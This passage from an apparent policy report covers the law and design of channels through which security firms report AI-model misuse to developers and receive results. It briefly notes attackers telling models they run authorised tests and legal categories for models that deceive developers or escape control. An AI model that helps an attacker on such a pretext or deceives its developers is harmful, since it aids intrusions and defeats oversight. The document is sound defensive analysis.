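The patients' records are harder to share because health data needs a further legal ground beyond legitimate interests. The GDPR also restricts private companies' use of data about criminal offences, which could cover a report that a named person attacked the clinic. It is less clear how far that restriction applies to mere suspicion, and national laws differ. A firm can reduce the risk by reporting what an account did without claiming to know who was behind it.

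When a clinic hires a security firm, the clinic usually still decides why and how its data is used. The firm has to follow the clinic's instructions and can't override them by citing its own interest in catching criminals. If the firm sends personal data to a developer in the United States, it also needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as the EU's standard contract terms. Some developers have European subsidiaries that can receive the report, but the firm should ask whether staff outside Europe will read it.

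### What the developer may disclose

Receiving the clinic's evidence is much easier for a developer than responding to it. The developer can search its own records, close the account and write "we found it and acted" without revealing much about the user. But the firm may want the user's other addresses, the malware the model wrote, or the names of other victims.

The main US limit is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages may disclose them. A company covered by the law may not knowingly give the content of messages to anyone, including another company, unless an exception applies. But it may give records about a customer, such as names, connection times and internet addresses, to anyone except a government body.

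A developer could therefore give the clinic's firm every internet address the intruder's account had used, and the firm could search for them immediately. If the clinic belonged to a county, the developer might need a subpoena or other legal process before giving the county the same list, because the law's definition of a government body includes parts of state and local government.

#### Does the 1986 law cover AI services?

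Lawyers disagree less about whether the law covers chatbot conversations than its age might suggest. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and replies are both "contents". For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though a computer answers. Search queries and form entries have also counted as contents. Pell and Salgado (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the law's legislative history in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. Lawyers on a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie also thought the law likely covers many chatbots.

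The federal government has acted as though it agrees. In 2025, investigators cited the Stored Communications Act when they applied for a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a user, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application for email records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) also treats the law as relevant to chatbot data. Neither the warrant application nor the report is a court ruling that the law limits what a developer may voluntarily tell a security firm.

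One court has supported a different reading, though in a case about social media. A murder defendant sought records from Snap and Meta, and in 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Stored Communications Act did not protect messages on their platforms, because the companies could access and use their customers' information for their own business.

The argument comes from a U.S. Code provision on companies that store or process data for customers. It protects that data only if the company is not allowed to access it to provide any other service. By the same reasoning, conversations with a free chatbot could be unprotected if the developer uses them to train models. Conversations on a business service would have a stronger claim to protection if the developer promises not to use them for anything else. Developers may therefore be freer to disclose the conversations they train on,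 in which users already have less privacy.

The ruling may not last, so it is a risky basis for a developer's disclosure policy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) filed a brief asking the California Supreme Court to reject it, and listed the case as pending. The digital rights group EFF has also asked the court to overrule it, arguing that users can reasonably expect a company not to pass on their messages even if it can read them.

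#### The exceptions

If the Stored Communications Act applies, the developer needs an exception before it can disclose prompts. Four are relevant:

- **Consent.** The sender or intended recipient of a message can agree to its disclosure. For some services, so can the account holder.
- **Protecting the company.** The company may disclose content when this is necessary to protect its own rights or property.
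- **Evidence found by accident.** It may give law enforcement content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.
- **Emergencies.** It may disclose content to a government body if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that disclosure can't wait.

Consent works best when the intruder used a stolen key, because the key's owner will probably agree. When the intruder opened the account, the developer might argue that accepting its terms amounted to consent. It might also argue that it was the intended recipient of the prompts and can consent on its own behalf. Both arguments are plausible, but the second would leave users with little protection under a law meant to protect them.

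The exception for protecting the developer could cover evidence that an intruder was stealing access to the model. It is a weaker basis for helping the clinic, since the stolen patient records don't belong to the developer. The emergency exception could apply if the attack had disabled life-support machines, but it would let the developer tell only the police and not the security firm.

The 2015 Act may allow broader sharing. It permits the sharing of indicators notwithstanding other laws, and the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice read this as overriding conflicting privacy laws. Under that reading, a developer could send the firm a prompt describing how the intruder exploited the clinic's network. The malware written in the session would probably qualify too. General conversation from the same account would not, and neither would text covered only by the final category,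 because that category doesn't override another law's prohibition.

Whenever the 2015 Act lapses, developers lose this permission. A security firm can often continue with its client's consent, but a developer can't realistically ask the intruder for it. Developers could therefore reply less often during a lapse, even while security firms keep sending reports.

#### The developer's own promises

A developer must also honor its privacy policy and contracts. Privacy policies commonly reserve a right to disclose data to deal with fraud or protect people from harm. Business contracts usually require more confidentiality, and the 2015 Act leaves them in force, as it does the security firm's contract. A developer that wants to answer defenders needs customer terms that specify what it will disclose and when.

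The promises can also influence how courts see users' privacy. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, describes a February ruling in *United States v. Heppner*, in which a defendant had used Claude to prepare material about his defence. The court refused to treat the material as privileged. It found that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a publicly available AI platform, citing Claude's privacy terms. The ruling concerned legal privilege in one criminal case and didn't give developers permission to publish conversations or send them to security firms.

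For European users, the developer needs its own legal basis under the GDPR before sending anything back. That basis can be legitimate interests, including those of a third party such as the clinic. But when a business customer uses a model to process its own data, the developer often acts on that customer's instructions, which makes it harder to justify independently deciding to disclose the data.

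### Competition law and government councils

Competition law matters most when the evidence passes between rivals, such as from OpenAI to Anthropic, or from a security firm to Google. Under the 2015 Act, companies can exchange threat indicators and help each other with an investigation without violating US antitrust law, as long as the purpose is cybersecurity. The Act doesn't permit boycotts, price-fixing, or exchanges of prices or customer lists.

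If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a clinic was attacked from a certain address, the exemption should apply. A list of everyone Anthropic has banned, without any evidence of attacks, looks more like a customer list. An agreement between the companies not to serve those people could look like a boycott. The companies can reduce the risk by sharing evidence about particular attacks and deciding separately how to respond.

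The exemption is less certain to cover evidence that a rival has copied a model's outputs. If the copying only breaks the developer's terms and doesn't involve unauthorised access, it may not be a cybersecurity threat under the Act. Ordinary competition law would then apply to a developer that shared such evidence through the Frontier Model Forum. Losing the exemption wouldn't by itself make the exchange illegal. US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, but they were referring to technical information about attacks.

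Another arrangement, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), let infrastructure companies and government agencies meet and agree on recommendations outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act for nearly two decades. The Act normally requires advisory groups to hold open meetings and publish records. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* reports that the Department of Homeland Security cancelled CIPAC in March 2025. Companies did not lose a general protection from liability as a result, although people sometimes discuss the cancellation as though they had.

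The department established ANCHOR-CI in July 2026 to replace CIPAC. Its councils advise the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). CyberScoop expects it to play a similar role to CIPAC's. The councils could help companies agree on how to report misuse, but a clinic's security firm doesn't need the protection of either body to send an API key to Anthropic.

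### Duties to report to authorities

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require AI developers to report some incidents to governments, but neither requires them to share that information with the victim's security firm.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which many large developers have signed, sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model is five days.

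SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a security firm could use this route, but the office has no duty to pass the report to a developer.

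Few of the known misuse cases would qualify in California. One category covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The OALABS attacker gave the agents a lot of freedom, but there is no public evidence of damage on that scale. The other categories cover stolen model files, loss of control over a model, and models that deceive their developers.

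These rules offer a test of the Frontier Model Forum's warning that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Suppose the Lyon clinic's firm tells a developer that the developer's model helped to shut down an emergency department. The developer may not have known about the attack. Under the EU's code of practice, the reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the firm's message could trigger it.

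The warning is therefore correct about Europe, at least for serious attacks, but much less persuasive for California, where a report about an ordinary break-in would hardly ever meet the definition. In both places, the duty comes from the harm and the developer's knowledge of it, whether or not the developer belongs to a sharing scheme, so a developer that already knows about the attack can't avoid the duty by keeping quiet.

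A developer could avoid learning about attacks by making reports hard to submit. Regulators can discourage this by treating outside reports as evidence of good practice and by punishing late reporting more than the underlying mistake. Exempting anything learned through a sharing scheme would be worse, because a developer could use the scheme to keep serious incidents from the authorities.

The 2015 Act offers more limited protection. Federal and state governments generally can't use threat indicators shared with the federal government under the Act to regulate a company's lawful activities, although the indicators may inform cybersecurity rules. But the Act doesn't cancel any other duty to inform the federal government, and a company can't satisfy or escape such a duty by voluntarily sending the same evidence to CISA.

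### The privacy objection

These channels pose the greatest risk to users who have done nothing wrong. An account may match the clinic's evidence because someone stole its key, an office shares one internet address, or a researcher ran the malware to study it. The owner could lose access to a service their business depends on without learning who accused them.

The 2015 Act protects these users less than it protects the clinic's patients. A company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, but information about the suspected attacker usually is, so it can stay in the report even if the suspicion later proves false. The Act's liability protection makes it harder for a wrongly accused person to sue whoever shared the information. That person may still have a claim over a mistaken ban, because the Act protects information sharing, but not every decision the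 developer makes afterwards.

A deeper objection concerns searches by prompt. In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case knew their suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators used the question, the reply and an approximate date to get a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the account. The Congressional Research Service describes this as possibly the first federal "reverse warrant" for a chatbot, meaning a warrant that uses the text of a conversation to find the user.

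When a security firm sends a developer a prompt and asks it to find the account that typed it, the developer runs much the same search as it would under a warrant, but without a judge's approval. The US Constitution's limits on searches generally apply to the government and people acting for it, not to a company searching its own records for its own reasons. If the firm later gives the result to the police, the government may learn who typed the prompt without asking for a warrant.

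Such searches can also become routine. Pfefferkorn points to geofence warrants, which order a company to identify the phones near a certain place. Once Google began complying, these grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. Pfefferkorn wants AI companies to resist overly broad requests from the start, because a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably list everyone who sent that prompt.

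Defenders of sharing have a good answer to part of this, because the developer already searches its service for misuse and users have agreed to rules against it. A report about a particular attack lets the developer look at a few sessions instead of reading many more to find the intruder. The clinic's patients also have a privacy interest, and closing the account may keep their records from spreading further.

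The case for searching users' conversations is weaker when a report is vague or comes from someone with no victim to protect. A company could use the channel to look for a critic, a former employee or a journalist's source by sending the developer a phrase that person had likely typed. Developers should ask which attack the evidence came from and refuse searches that aren't connected to one.

Existing law and company policies offer several other safeguards:

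- The 2015 Act requires companies to protect the indicators they hold from unauthorised access, and lets the sender restrict their use.
- OpenAI's policy is to give US law enforcement a user's content only in response to a valid warrant or equivalent. It also requires requests to identify the account unambiguously. Pfefferkorn considers xAI's policy less clear, because it lists subpoenas and court orders alongside warrants.
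- The monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 can limit what their staff read.

These safeguards deal mainly with how much information leaves the developer and do less for a user whose account the developer closes by mistake. Notice, human review and a way to appeal would help that user, though the developer may need to delay the notice while the clinic removes the intruder. OpenAI's warrant policy doesn't settle what happens when the information first passes to a private firm.

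The 1986 Stored Communications Act leaves the same gap for customer records. A developer may voluntarily give a security firm the intruder's internet addresses, while the police would need legal process or an exception to get them. The law generally doesn't stop the firm from then passing the addresses to the police, because the firm didn't provide the communications service. The developer can close much of this gap by attaching a condition that lets the firm use the addresses to protect the clinic but bars it from giving them to the police unless the law requires it. If the addresses are indicators shared under the 2015 Act, the firm must respect that condition.

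## What a working feedback loop would require

The law often allows a security firm to report an attacker's account and the developer to send something back, but it rarely requires either. In a full feedback loop, a defender reports evidence, the developer matches it and acts, and the defender and others at risk learn the result. Nobody has published measurements of this cycle for AI models, but researchers have spent more than a decade measuring how security companies share malware and how owners of hacked websites respond to warnings.

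### How much security companies share

Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tracked what happens to a suspicious program after someone sends it to a security company. They wrote harmless programs that imitated a keylogger (malware that records typing), each of which contacted a unique web address. They sent the programs to 30 companies that accept files from the public, then watched which machines contacted the addresses. Each time a program ran, it left a new copy with its history encoded in the address, so the researchers could tell when one company had passed a file to another.

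Twenty of the 30 companies (67%) analysed the program, and the first analysis almost always came within half an hour. Only 17% shared what they had found, often hours or days later. Two of the 30 helped get one of the domains suspended by a registrar, the company that sells web domains. Suspension took 8 to 11 days, although some services blocked the domains within a day.

The 17% figure may be too low. Some companies that didn't share the program did share its web address, and others may have decided that a harmless program wasn't worth sharing. The delays are more relevant to AI misuse. These companies took minutes to analyse a file that nobody considered confidential, but much longer to share the results. A firm has more reasons to hesitate when the evidence is in a client's logs.

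Privacy is one reason firms may withhold misuse evidence. *A SoK for SoCs* includes a survey of 18practitioners at five organisations, all of whom routinely produce and share threat information. Seventeen chose the exposure of private personal or organisational information as a difficulty, more than chose noisy logs (13) or incompatible formats (7). The survey was multiple-choice and allowed several answers, so it doesn't show how often this concern stops a report. The concern probably applies at least as strongly to misuse evidence, because an attacker's prompt log often contains the victim's data.

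### Whether reports lead to action

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment on websites spreading malware. Within a day, 32% of sites that got a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of sites that got no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. A notice with minimal detail worked about as well as none, and a second notice from another sender didn't help.

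Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2015) ran a larger randomised trial for *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup*. They sent 480 reports to hosting companies and site owners, each in the name of an unknown individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. In the first of two malware campaigns, 65% to 81% of reported sites were clean after 16 days, compared with 35% of unreported sites. In the second, where the infection was harder to see, 44% to 49% of reported sites were clean, compared with 26% of unreported sites. The sender's reputation made no clear difference, though the first campaign had only about 20 sites per sender, too few to detect a modest effect.

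A more recent experiment, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), sent 1,522 emails to hosting companies and also found significantly more clean-up among those it notified.

The largest study is not a controlled experiment. Li, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Remedying Web Hijacking*, analysed 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected over 11 months. Google warned every owner in some way, so the researchers could only compare kinds of warning:

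| Warning | Sites cleaned up |
|---|---|
| A label in Google's search results | 43% |
| A browser warning, a search label and an email to the site's registered contact | 55% |
| A direct message to owners who had signed up for Google's site tools | 77% to 82% |

The message itself probably made most of the difference. Owners who sign up may be more capable than others, but those who had signed up and got no message did only slightly better than those who had never signed up.

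Li and colleagues also report that Vasek and Moore's groups included 53 sites that received a detailed notice and 45 that received none. A simple calculation suggests that, with so few sites, the 16-day difference could be due to chance, but the first-day difference probably isn't. The later trial makes the overall result much more convincing.

These percentages don't carry over to AI developers. A hosting company can see the malware on a reported page and usually wants the page gone. A developer has to search private records, and may cut off a paying customer if it gets the answer wrong. Detailed reports and a direct route to someone who can act are probably still valuable. Attackers hijacked 12% of the cleaned sites again within 30 days, and AI developers may also face repeat abuse, since a banned attacker can open another account.

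### How little different sources overlap

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the indicators that two leading companies sell to subscribers. For the 22 groups of attackers that both companies claimed to track, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When both companies listed the same indicator, one listed it a month after the other on average. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), which compared public and commercial lists, also found significant limits in their coverage and accuracy.

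A developer that hears from one security firm will probably miss much of what other firms know. But firms' evidence of misuse could overlap more than their evidence about internet addresses, because attackers can switch among thousands of addresses but only a few leading developers, so two firms that investigate the same attacker may well find the same account.

### A known address and verified reporters

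In the trial of sender reputation, 173 of the 240 messages to site owners bounced, mostly because the standard address for abuse reports didn't exist. Only one message to a hosting company bounced. Large AI developers have working addresses, but none meant for evidence of misuse from security firms. Each developer should publish a single address for it, staffed at all hours by people who can save an account's records.

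Developers should also verify regular reporters in advance. A national response team or an ISAC could vouch for a small firm the developer has never heard of. Cetin and colleagues describe a similar practice in which some companies give certain senders "trusted complainer" status and act on their reports almost automatically.

In the same trial, an unknown person with a Gmail address did about as well as a respected organisation, which is a reason to doubt that verifying senders is worth the trouble. A strict verification rule would also shut out a hospital's IT team with excellent evidence and no contacts. But recipients in the trial could check the report by opening a web page. A developer can look up an API key just as easily, but it can't tell from its own records whether an unknown sender's client was really attacked.

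Developers should read every report, and whether a report is verified should affect only how much they do before checking it. An unverified report is enough reason to save records but not to close an account. Saving records does little harm to an innocent user beyond keeping their text stored for longer.

### A minimum evidence package

A developer can do little with "someone used your model to attack our client". A useful report contains:

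- an API key, account name, session identifier or exact piece of prompt text
- the time of each event, with the time zone and any known error in the clock
- the full web address of the service that the attacker's program called
- where the firm found the evidence and what connects it to an attack
- whether the attack is continuing, and whether the victim had authorised any testing
- who may see the report, and whom the developer can call

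The firm should also say how sure it is of each item. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) argues that the quality, context and confidence of shared threat information matter more than its quantity, because badly selected lists overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

There is a precedent for agreeing on such a list. StopBadware, the anti-malware organisation in the sender-reputation trial, wrote rules for reporting malicious web addresses with a group from several industries. According to Dark Reading's *New best practices aim to improve reporting process*, StopBadware claimed that about two thirds of the addresses it reported under a draft of these rules were taken down or cleaned up. Many of them may have been cleaned up without a report, since 45% of the sites that received no notice in Vasek and Moore's experiment were clean after 16 days.

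The firm can send the first three items immediately, because they are enough for the developer to find and save the records and usually contain little information about the victim. It can send the rest after removing private details.

Language models can help remove victims' details from incident reports. *A SoK for SoCs* describes a test in which researchers added an invented victim's details to real reports and asked three models to take them out. When told to put privacy first, the models found nearly all of them. But they couldn't judge which details the recipient needed, so an analyst still has to check the result.

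### Legal terms agreed beforehand

Besides its client's advance permission, the firm needs standing terms with each developer. These terms need to cover what the developer may use the evidence for, how long it may keep the evidence, whom it may tell, and what it will send back to the firm. They should work even while the US law on sharing threat information has lapsed.

A client's advance permission should cover only keys, attackers' addresses, times and commands. A client that signs a broader clause can't know what evidence it will cover, and may object later if a log containing its customers' records goes to an AI company. Prompt logs and stolen files can be left to a separate decision, and the client should be able to withdraw its permission for a particular investigation.

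Standard terms for sharing evidence would save small security firms from negotiating with companies thousands of times their size. If each developer writes its own terms, the firms will mostly have to accept them, so it would be better for an industry body that includes security firms to write the standard terms.

### Where the days go

The numbers in this timetable are invented. A victim discovers an intrusion on day 0. The security firm takes 5 days to recognise that the attacker used a certain model. Lawyers take 14 days to clear the report, and the firm takes 2 more to find the right contact and deliver it. Matching can begin on day 21.

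If the developer keeps text for 30 days and nothing has flagged the account, the oldest text surviving on day 21 dates from nine days before discovery. If the lawyers need only one day, matching begins on day 8 and the text goes back 22 days before discovery.

| Change to the process | Matching begins | Oldest surviving text |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 21 | 9 days before discovery |
| Clearance takes 1 day | Day 8 | 22 days before discovery |
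| Clearance takes 1 day and delivery is immediate | Day 6 | 24 days before discovery |
| The firm sends the key and times at once, under terms agreed beforehand | Day 5 | 25 days before discovery |
| No change, and the report waits 10 days in the developer's queue | Day 31 | 1 day after discovery |

Suppose the attacker broke in 20 days before discovery and used the model throughout. The slow process loses the evidence from the first 11 days, including the break-in, which is the part most likely to explain how the attacker chose the victim and got in. Clearing the report in one day preserves the evidence from all 20 days.

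In the last row, the developer loses all the text from before the discovery because of its own delay, even though the firm and its lawyers have done their work. A developer can avoid this by saving the records when the report arrives, even if nobody has time to read them until later.

Even a faster legal process cannot recover text that is no longer stored. If the intrusion began months earlier, as in the SesameOp case, the text from the break-in has already been deleted, and under zero data retention it may never have been stored.

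It's also unclear whether legal clearance is the slowest step, because the documented cases don't give the dates needed to tell. The practitioners' concern about private information makes it plausible, but recognising that a model was involved, which no contract can speed up, could easily take longer than five days.

### A deadline for matching

Under the suggested timetable, the developer should save the relevant records within a day and send a first answer within about five working days. Software can save the records, so even a small developer with no night staff could meet the first deadline.

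Recipients often don't answer if nothing obliges them to. After their experiment, Galloway and colleagues, a university team, told all 30 security companies about the weaknesses they had found in the companies' products. They wrote again a month later to those that hadn't replied. Seventeen of the 30 acknowledged the message.

The deadline is for replying, and a developer that needs longer to investigate can take more time once the records are safe. "We found no match" and "we found two possible accounts and are still checking" should both count as answers. Developers may fear that a deadline will push their staff into hasty matches, and it could if a name were the only acceptable answer.

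### Proportionate action with appeal

The developer's response should depend on how strong the match is and how much harm a mistake would cause. Cancelling a leaked key or reading a suspicious session requires little proof, but banning an account requires evidence that its owner took part in the attack, rather than someone using a stolen key.

Owners also need a way to contest a decision, and Google's experience suggests that appeals can work on a large scale. Owners in the website study filed more than 170,000 appeals asking Google to remove a warning. An analyst or an automatic scan checked each site, and about 80% of the owners who appealed had cleaned up their sites by their first appeal.

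An AI developer has a harder job than Google, which could rescan a site to check whether the malware was gone. The developer has to judge a person's explanation, and attackers already tell models that they are running authorised tests. Someone other than the person who closed the account will need to ask for proof, such as a contract with the company supposedly being tested.

Criminals will also appeal, perhaps to learn what the developer knows. The developer can name the broken rule in the notice without listing the evidence, and can delay the notice until the victim has removed the intruder. Withholding the evidence makes it harder for an honest account owner to appeal, since they may not know which session to explain. The reviewer should tell them the session's date and general subject once it is safe.

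### A result returned to the reporter

Of the 480 reports in the sender-reputation trial, 89 got a reply, and only 11 of the replies clearly came from a human. But 48% of the recipients who never replied had cleaned up their sites after 16 days.

The researchers knew this because they could visit the sites. A security firm can't check an AI account that way, so if the developer doesn't reply, the firm may keep searching for an intruder who has already lost access, or stop reporting because nothing seems to happen.

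A short, standard answer would solve most of this:

- We found the account and acted.
- We found it and will act later.
- We searched complete records and found no match.
- The records no longer exist.
- Another company runs the service.
- We need more information.

The third and fourth answers are easy to confuse. If the developer searched complete records and found nothing, the firm has reason to doubt its theory about which model the attacker used. If the records are gone, the firm has no new reason to doubt that theory.

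Even these answers reveal something about a customer, so they would help anyone who used the channel to find a critic or a journalist's source. Developers should therefore give results only to verified reporters and send everyone else a receipt. The drawback is that the hospital's IT team would have to ask its ISAC or national response team to collect the answer.

### Onward warning to other developers

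Once a developer has confirmed a match, it should pass the attacker's internet addresses, characteristic prompts and methods to other developers. Otherwise each developer has to wait for its own report about the same attacker. Vasek and Moore found that a second notice doesn't help, but they measured repeated notices about the same site, so their finding isn't evidence against sharing between developers. It does suggest that a victim and its security firm needn't both write to the same developer.

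One mistake could lead to a ban everywhere. Galloway and colleagues warn that security companies can create an illusion of consensus by repeating each other's verdicts. Five developers might each see that four others have closed an account and conclude that the evidence must be strong, when all five are relying on the same doubtful match.

A warning should identify the original source, include the evidence and leave out any instruction to ban. Each developer should act only on misuse it finds in its own records. If a developer reverses its decision on appeal, it should tell everyone it warned.

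### Published counts

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether a feedback loop is working unless the companies publish numbers. Twice a year, each developer could publish how many reports it received, how many it matched, how many it answered on time, how often the records were already gone, and how many decisions it reversed on appeal. It should also publish the median time from report to action.

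Publicity may speed up the work. Cetin and colleagues cite their own earlier research on servers that criminals used to control malware. Companies dealt with publicly listed servers 2.8 times faster than with those that a private company had found and kept to itself. This doesn't prove that embarrassment was the cause, because the public lists may have reached more people who could act.

For web hosting, *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) recommends that independent researchers work with regulators to monitor how much abuse each company hosts. It also recommends limits on that amount.

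Counts like these can mislead. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) criticises earlier rankings for using methods that are not fully transparent and for how they adjust for company size. Suppose developer A matches 400 reports in six months while handling 10 trillion requests, and developer B matches 100 while handling 1 trillion. A has four times as many matches, but B has the higher rate, with 100 per trillion requests compared with A's 40.

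Even the adjusted figure would be a poor basis for a limit on misuse. A developer with a convenient reporting address and helpful staff will get more reports and match more of them, so its rate will rise because it is doing a better job. A developer that ignores its email would appear to have almost no misuse. Regulators and customers should compare developers on the share of reports they answer on time and on how often they lose the records.

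### False and malicious reports

The experiment with the 30 security companies shows how widely a false alarm can spread. The researchers' programs and the domains those programs contacted were harmless, yet some of the domains ended up on blocklists, and registrars suspended a few. The companies were not careless, because the researchers had designed the programs to look suspicious. But a malicious person might get a small company's domain blocked in the same way.

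Someone could send an AI developer a forged log that accuses a competitor's account of an attack. The developer can detect the forgery by saving the account's records and comparing them with the log, because the text won't match. If the records are gone, the developer should not act against the account based on the log alone.

A cleverer enemy could steal the competitor's API key, use it in a real attack and then report it. Every detail of the report would match because the session is genuine. If the developer treats the key's owner as a possible victim, the competitor loses only a few hours of service and learns that its key was stolen.

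An attacker could also send thousands of junk reports to bury a real one. Verified reporters should have a separate queue, and any firm that knowingly sends a false report should lose its place there. Firms shouldn't lose their place for an honest mistake, or they will keep quiet about doubtful cases. A report with a mistake can still be useful, as when ESET was wrong about where PromptLock came from but right about how it worked.

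### An attacker using several models

Suppose an attacker has accounts with three developers and can do the whole job with any one of their models. The security firm knows about only the first account, which the developer closes on day 1. The other two developers discover the attacker on their own and close the remaining accounts on days 4 and 9. Because the attacker has a working model until day 9, the first developer's quick response does very little to stop the attack.

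If an onward warning goes out on day 1 and each of the other developers takes two days to match and act, the attacker loses the last account on day 3. A common case number would let the firm send later evidence to all three developers without explaining the case again.

The design fails if the third developer isn't part of the arrangement, because the attacker moves there and carries on. If the victim wants every account closed at the same moment, one of the developers also has to get the victim's plan and tell the others when to close them.

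### An open-weight model

When the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, the developer has no records to search. It should tell the firm this within the usual deadline so the firm doesn't wait weeks for an answer.

If a hosting company ran the model, as in the LAMEHUG case, it needs the same kind of contact address, deadlines and appeals as a developer. Hosting companies far outnumber leading developers, and many are small, so requiring all of them to adopt the full design would be unrealistic. They could at least save records when a verified reporter asks.

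Published counts should list these cases separately. Otherwise a developer of open-weight models would appear to fail at matching, even though there was no account to find. The separate figure would also help show whether closing accounts pushes more attackers to open-weight models. If it does, the share of reports that nobody can match will rise, and the loop will be less useful than one would expect from the number of bans.

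### A police request to leave an account running

Suppose the police ask a developer to leave an attacker's account open for three weeks while they find out who is using it. The best argument for agreeing is that a ban only delays the attacker, while an arrest may stop them. But in the meantime, the attacker may use the model to help rob several companies, none of which agreed to the risk.

A victim may also ask for a delay, usually of a few days and mainly to protect itself. A police investigation, however, may take months, and the police may prefer that the victims notice nothing.

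The developer should ask the police for a written request from a named officer, with a reason and an end date. It should then check the account's recent sessions for other targets. If it finds any, it should warn them or block the harmful requests, and close the account if neither is enough. If the police insist on secrecy that would leave a known target exposed, the developer should refuse unless a court orders it to comply.

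In the United States, a developer that watches an account because the police asked it to may count as acting for the government, in which case constitutional limits on searches would apply. The police should therefore get a warrant for the conversations rather than rely on the company to share them voluntarily.

The promise to return a result is hardest to keep when the police ask the developer to leave an account open during an investigation. The developer may be unable to mention the police, but it can still send the standard answer that it has found the account and will act later. The security firm then knows to assume that the intruder still has access to the model. After the investigation ends, the developer should include the case in a published count of accounts that it left open at an authority's request.

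### Direct links, an industry hub or a government hub

These requirements could apply whether reports go directly to developers or through a central body. That choice affects how fast evidence moves, how much of the problem anyone sees, who is willing to report, and who pays.

| | Direct links | Industry hub | Government hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fastest, if the firm has a contact | An extra step, but staff can forward a key the same day | Probably slowest, because of procurement, clearances and legal review |
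| Coverage | Poor; each firm and developer sees its own cases | Good among members | Potentially widest, especially if reporting is compulsory |
| Trust | Strong between companies that know each other | Depends on rivals trusting a shared staff | Mixed; some companies fear penalties or wider use of their evidence |
| Cost | Low for one link, high for hundreds | Members' fees and a permanent staff | Public money, which a later government may withdraw |

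The number of direct agreements grows quickly as more companies take part. If 50 security firms each make an agreement with six developers, they need 300 agreements. With a hub, each company signs once, for a total of 56. Small firms gain most from a hub, since a large firm can manage six agreements and probably has contacts at all six developers.

An industry hub can cover most of a market when a few companies dominate it. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) describes a Dutch clearing house that collects reports of infected computers and passes them to internet providers. Nine providers and two other network organisations founded it, and the government paid part of the development cost. Its members had over 90% of the country's broadband market. A hub with the six largest AI developers might cover most use of closed models, but it would miss resellers and the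 many companies that host open-weight models.

Getting competitors to contribute is harder. Daniel (2025) writes in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that the security industry has struggled for decades to share good information on a large scale, especially under competitive pressure. Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, which exists to solve this problem, so the admission is unusually frank but also promotes the alliance. Volunteers can be easier to attract in an emergency. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues studied a coalition against pandemic-related cyber threats in *Helping hands* and reported that it had more than 4,000 members. A group that size can gather suspicious web addresses, but it is too large to be trusted with sensitive evidence such as a working API key.

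Any hub can also become a bottleneck. Galloway and colleagues found that four central companies handled much of the redistribution among the security companies they studied, and that a delay at one company slowed everyone who depended on it. In the timetable, if a hub took three days to check each report, the developer would lose three days of logs.

There is good reason to keep more than one reporting route. Wei and Heim describe US reporting of collisions between wildlife and aircraft. An estimated 91% of the collisions involving commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation authority. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that others have filed. Someone has to merge the duplicates, but the authority gets a fuller picture than any one group could provide.

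Experts seem to think sharing is worth paying for, though not the most cost-effective way to improve security. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to help rank possible projects. Better sharing of information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. These rankings are opinions about a very broad category, not measurements of a misuse hub. Several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from their recommendations, but they don't include sharing in their examples of recommendations that closely match what those companies sell.

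Direct links are the best place to start, because developers can publish an address and promise to save records without waiting for a new institution. An existing industry body could then vouch for small firms, forward warnings between developers and collect the counts. The government is most useful for identifying foreign attackers and reaching victims whom nobody else can contact, and it can do both without receiving every report.

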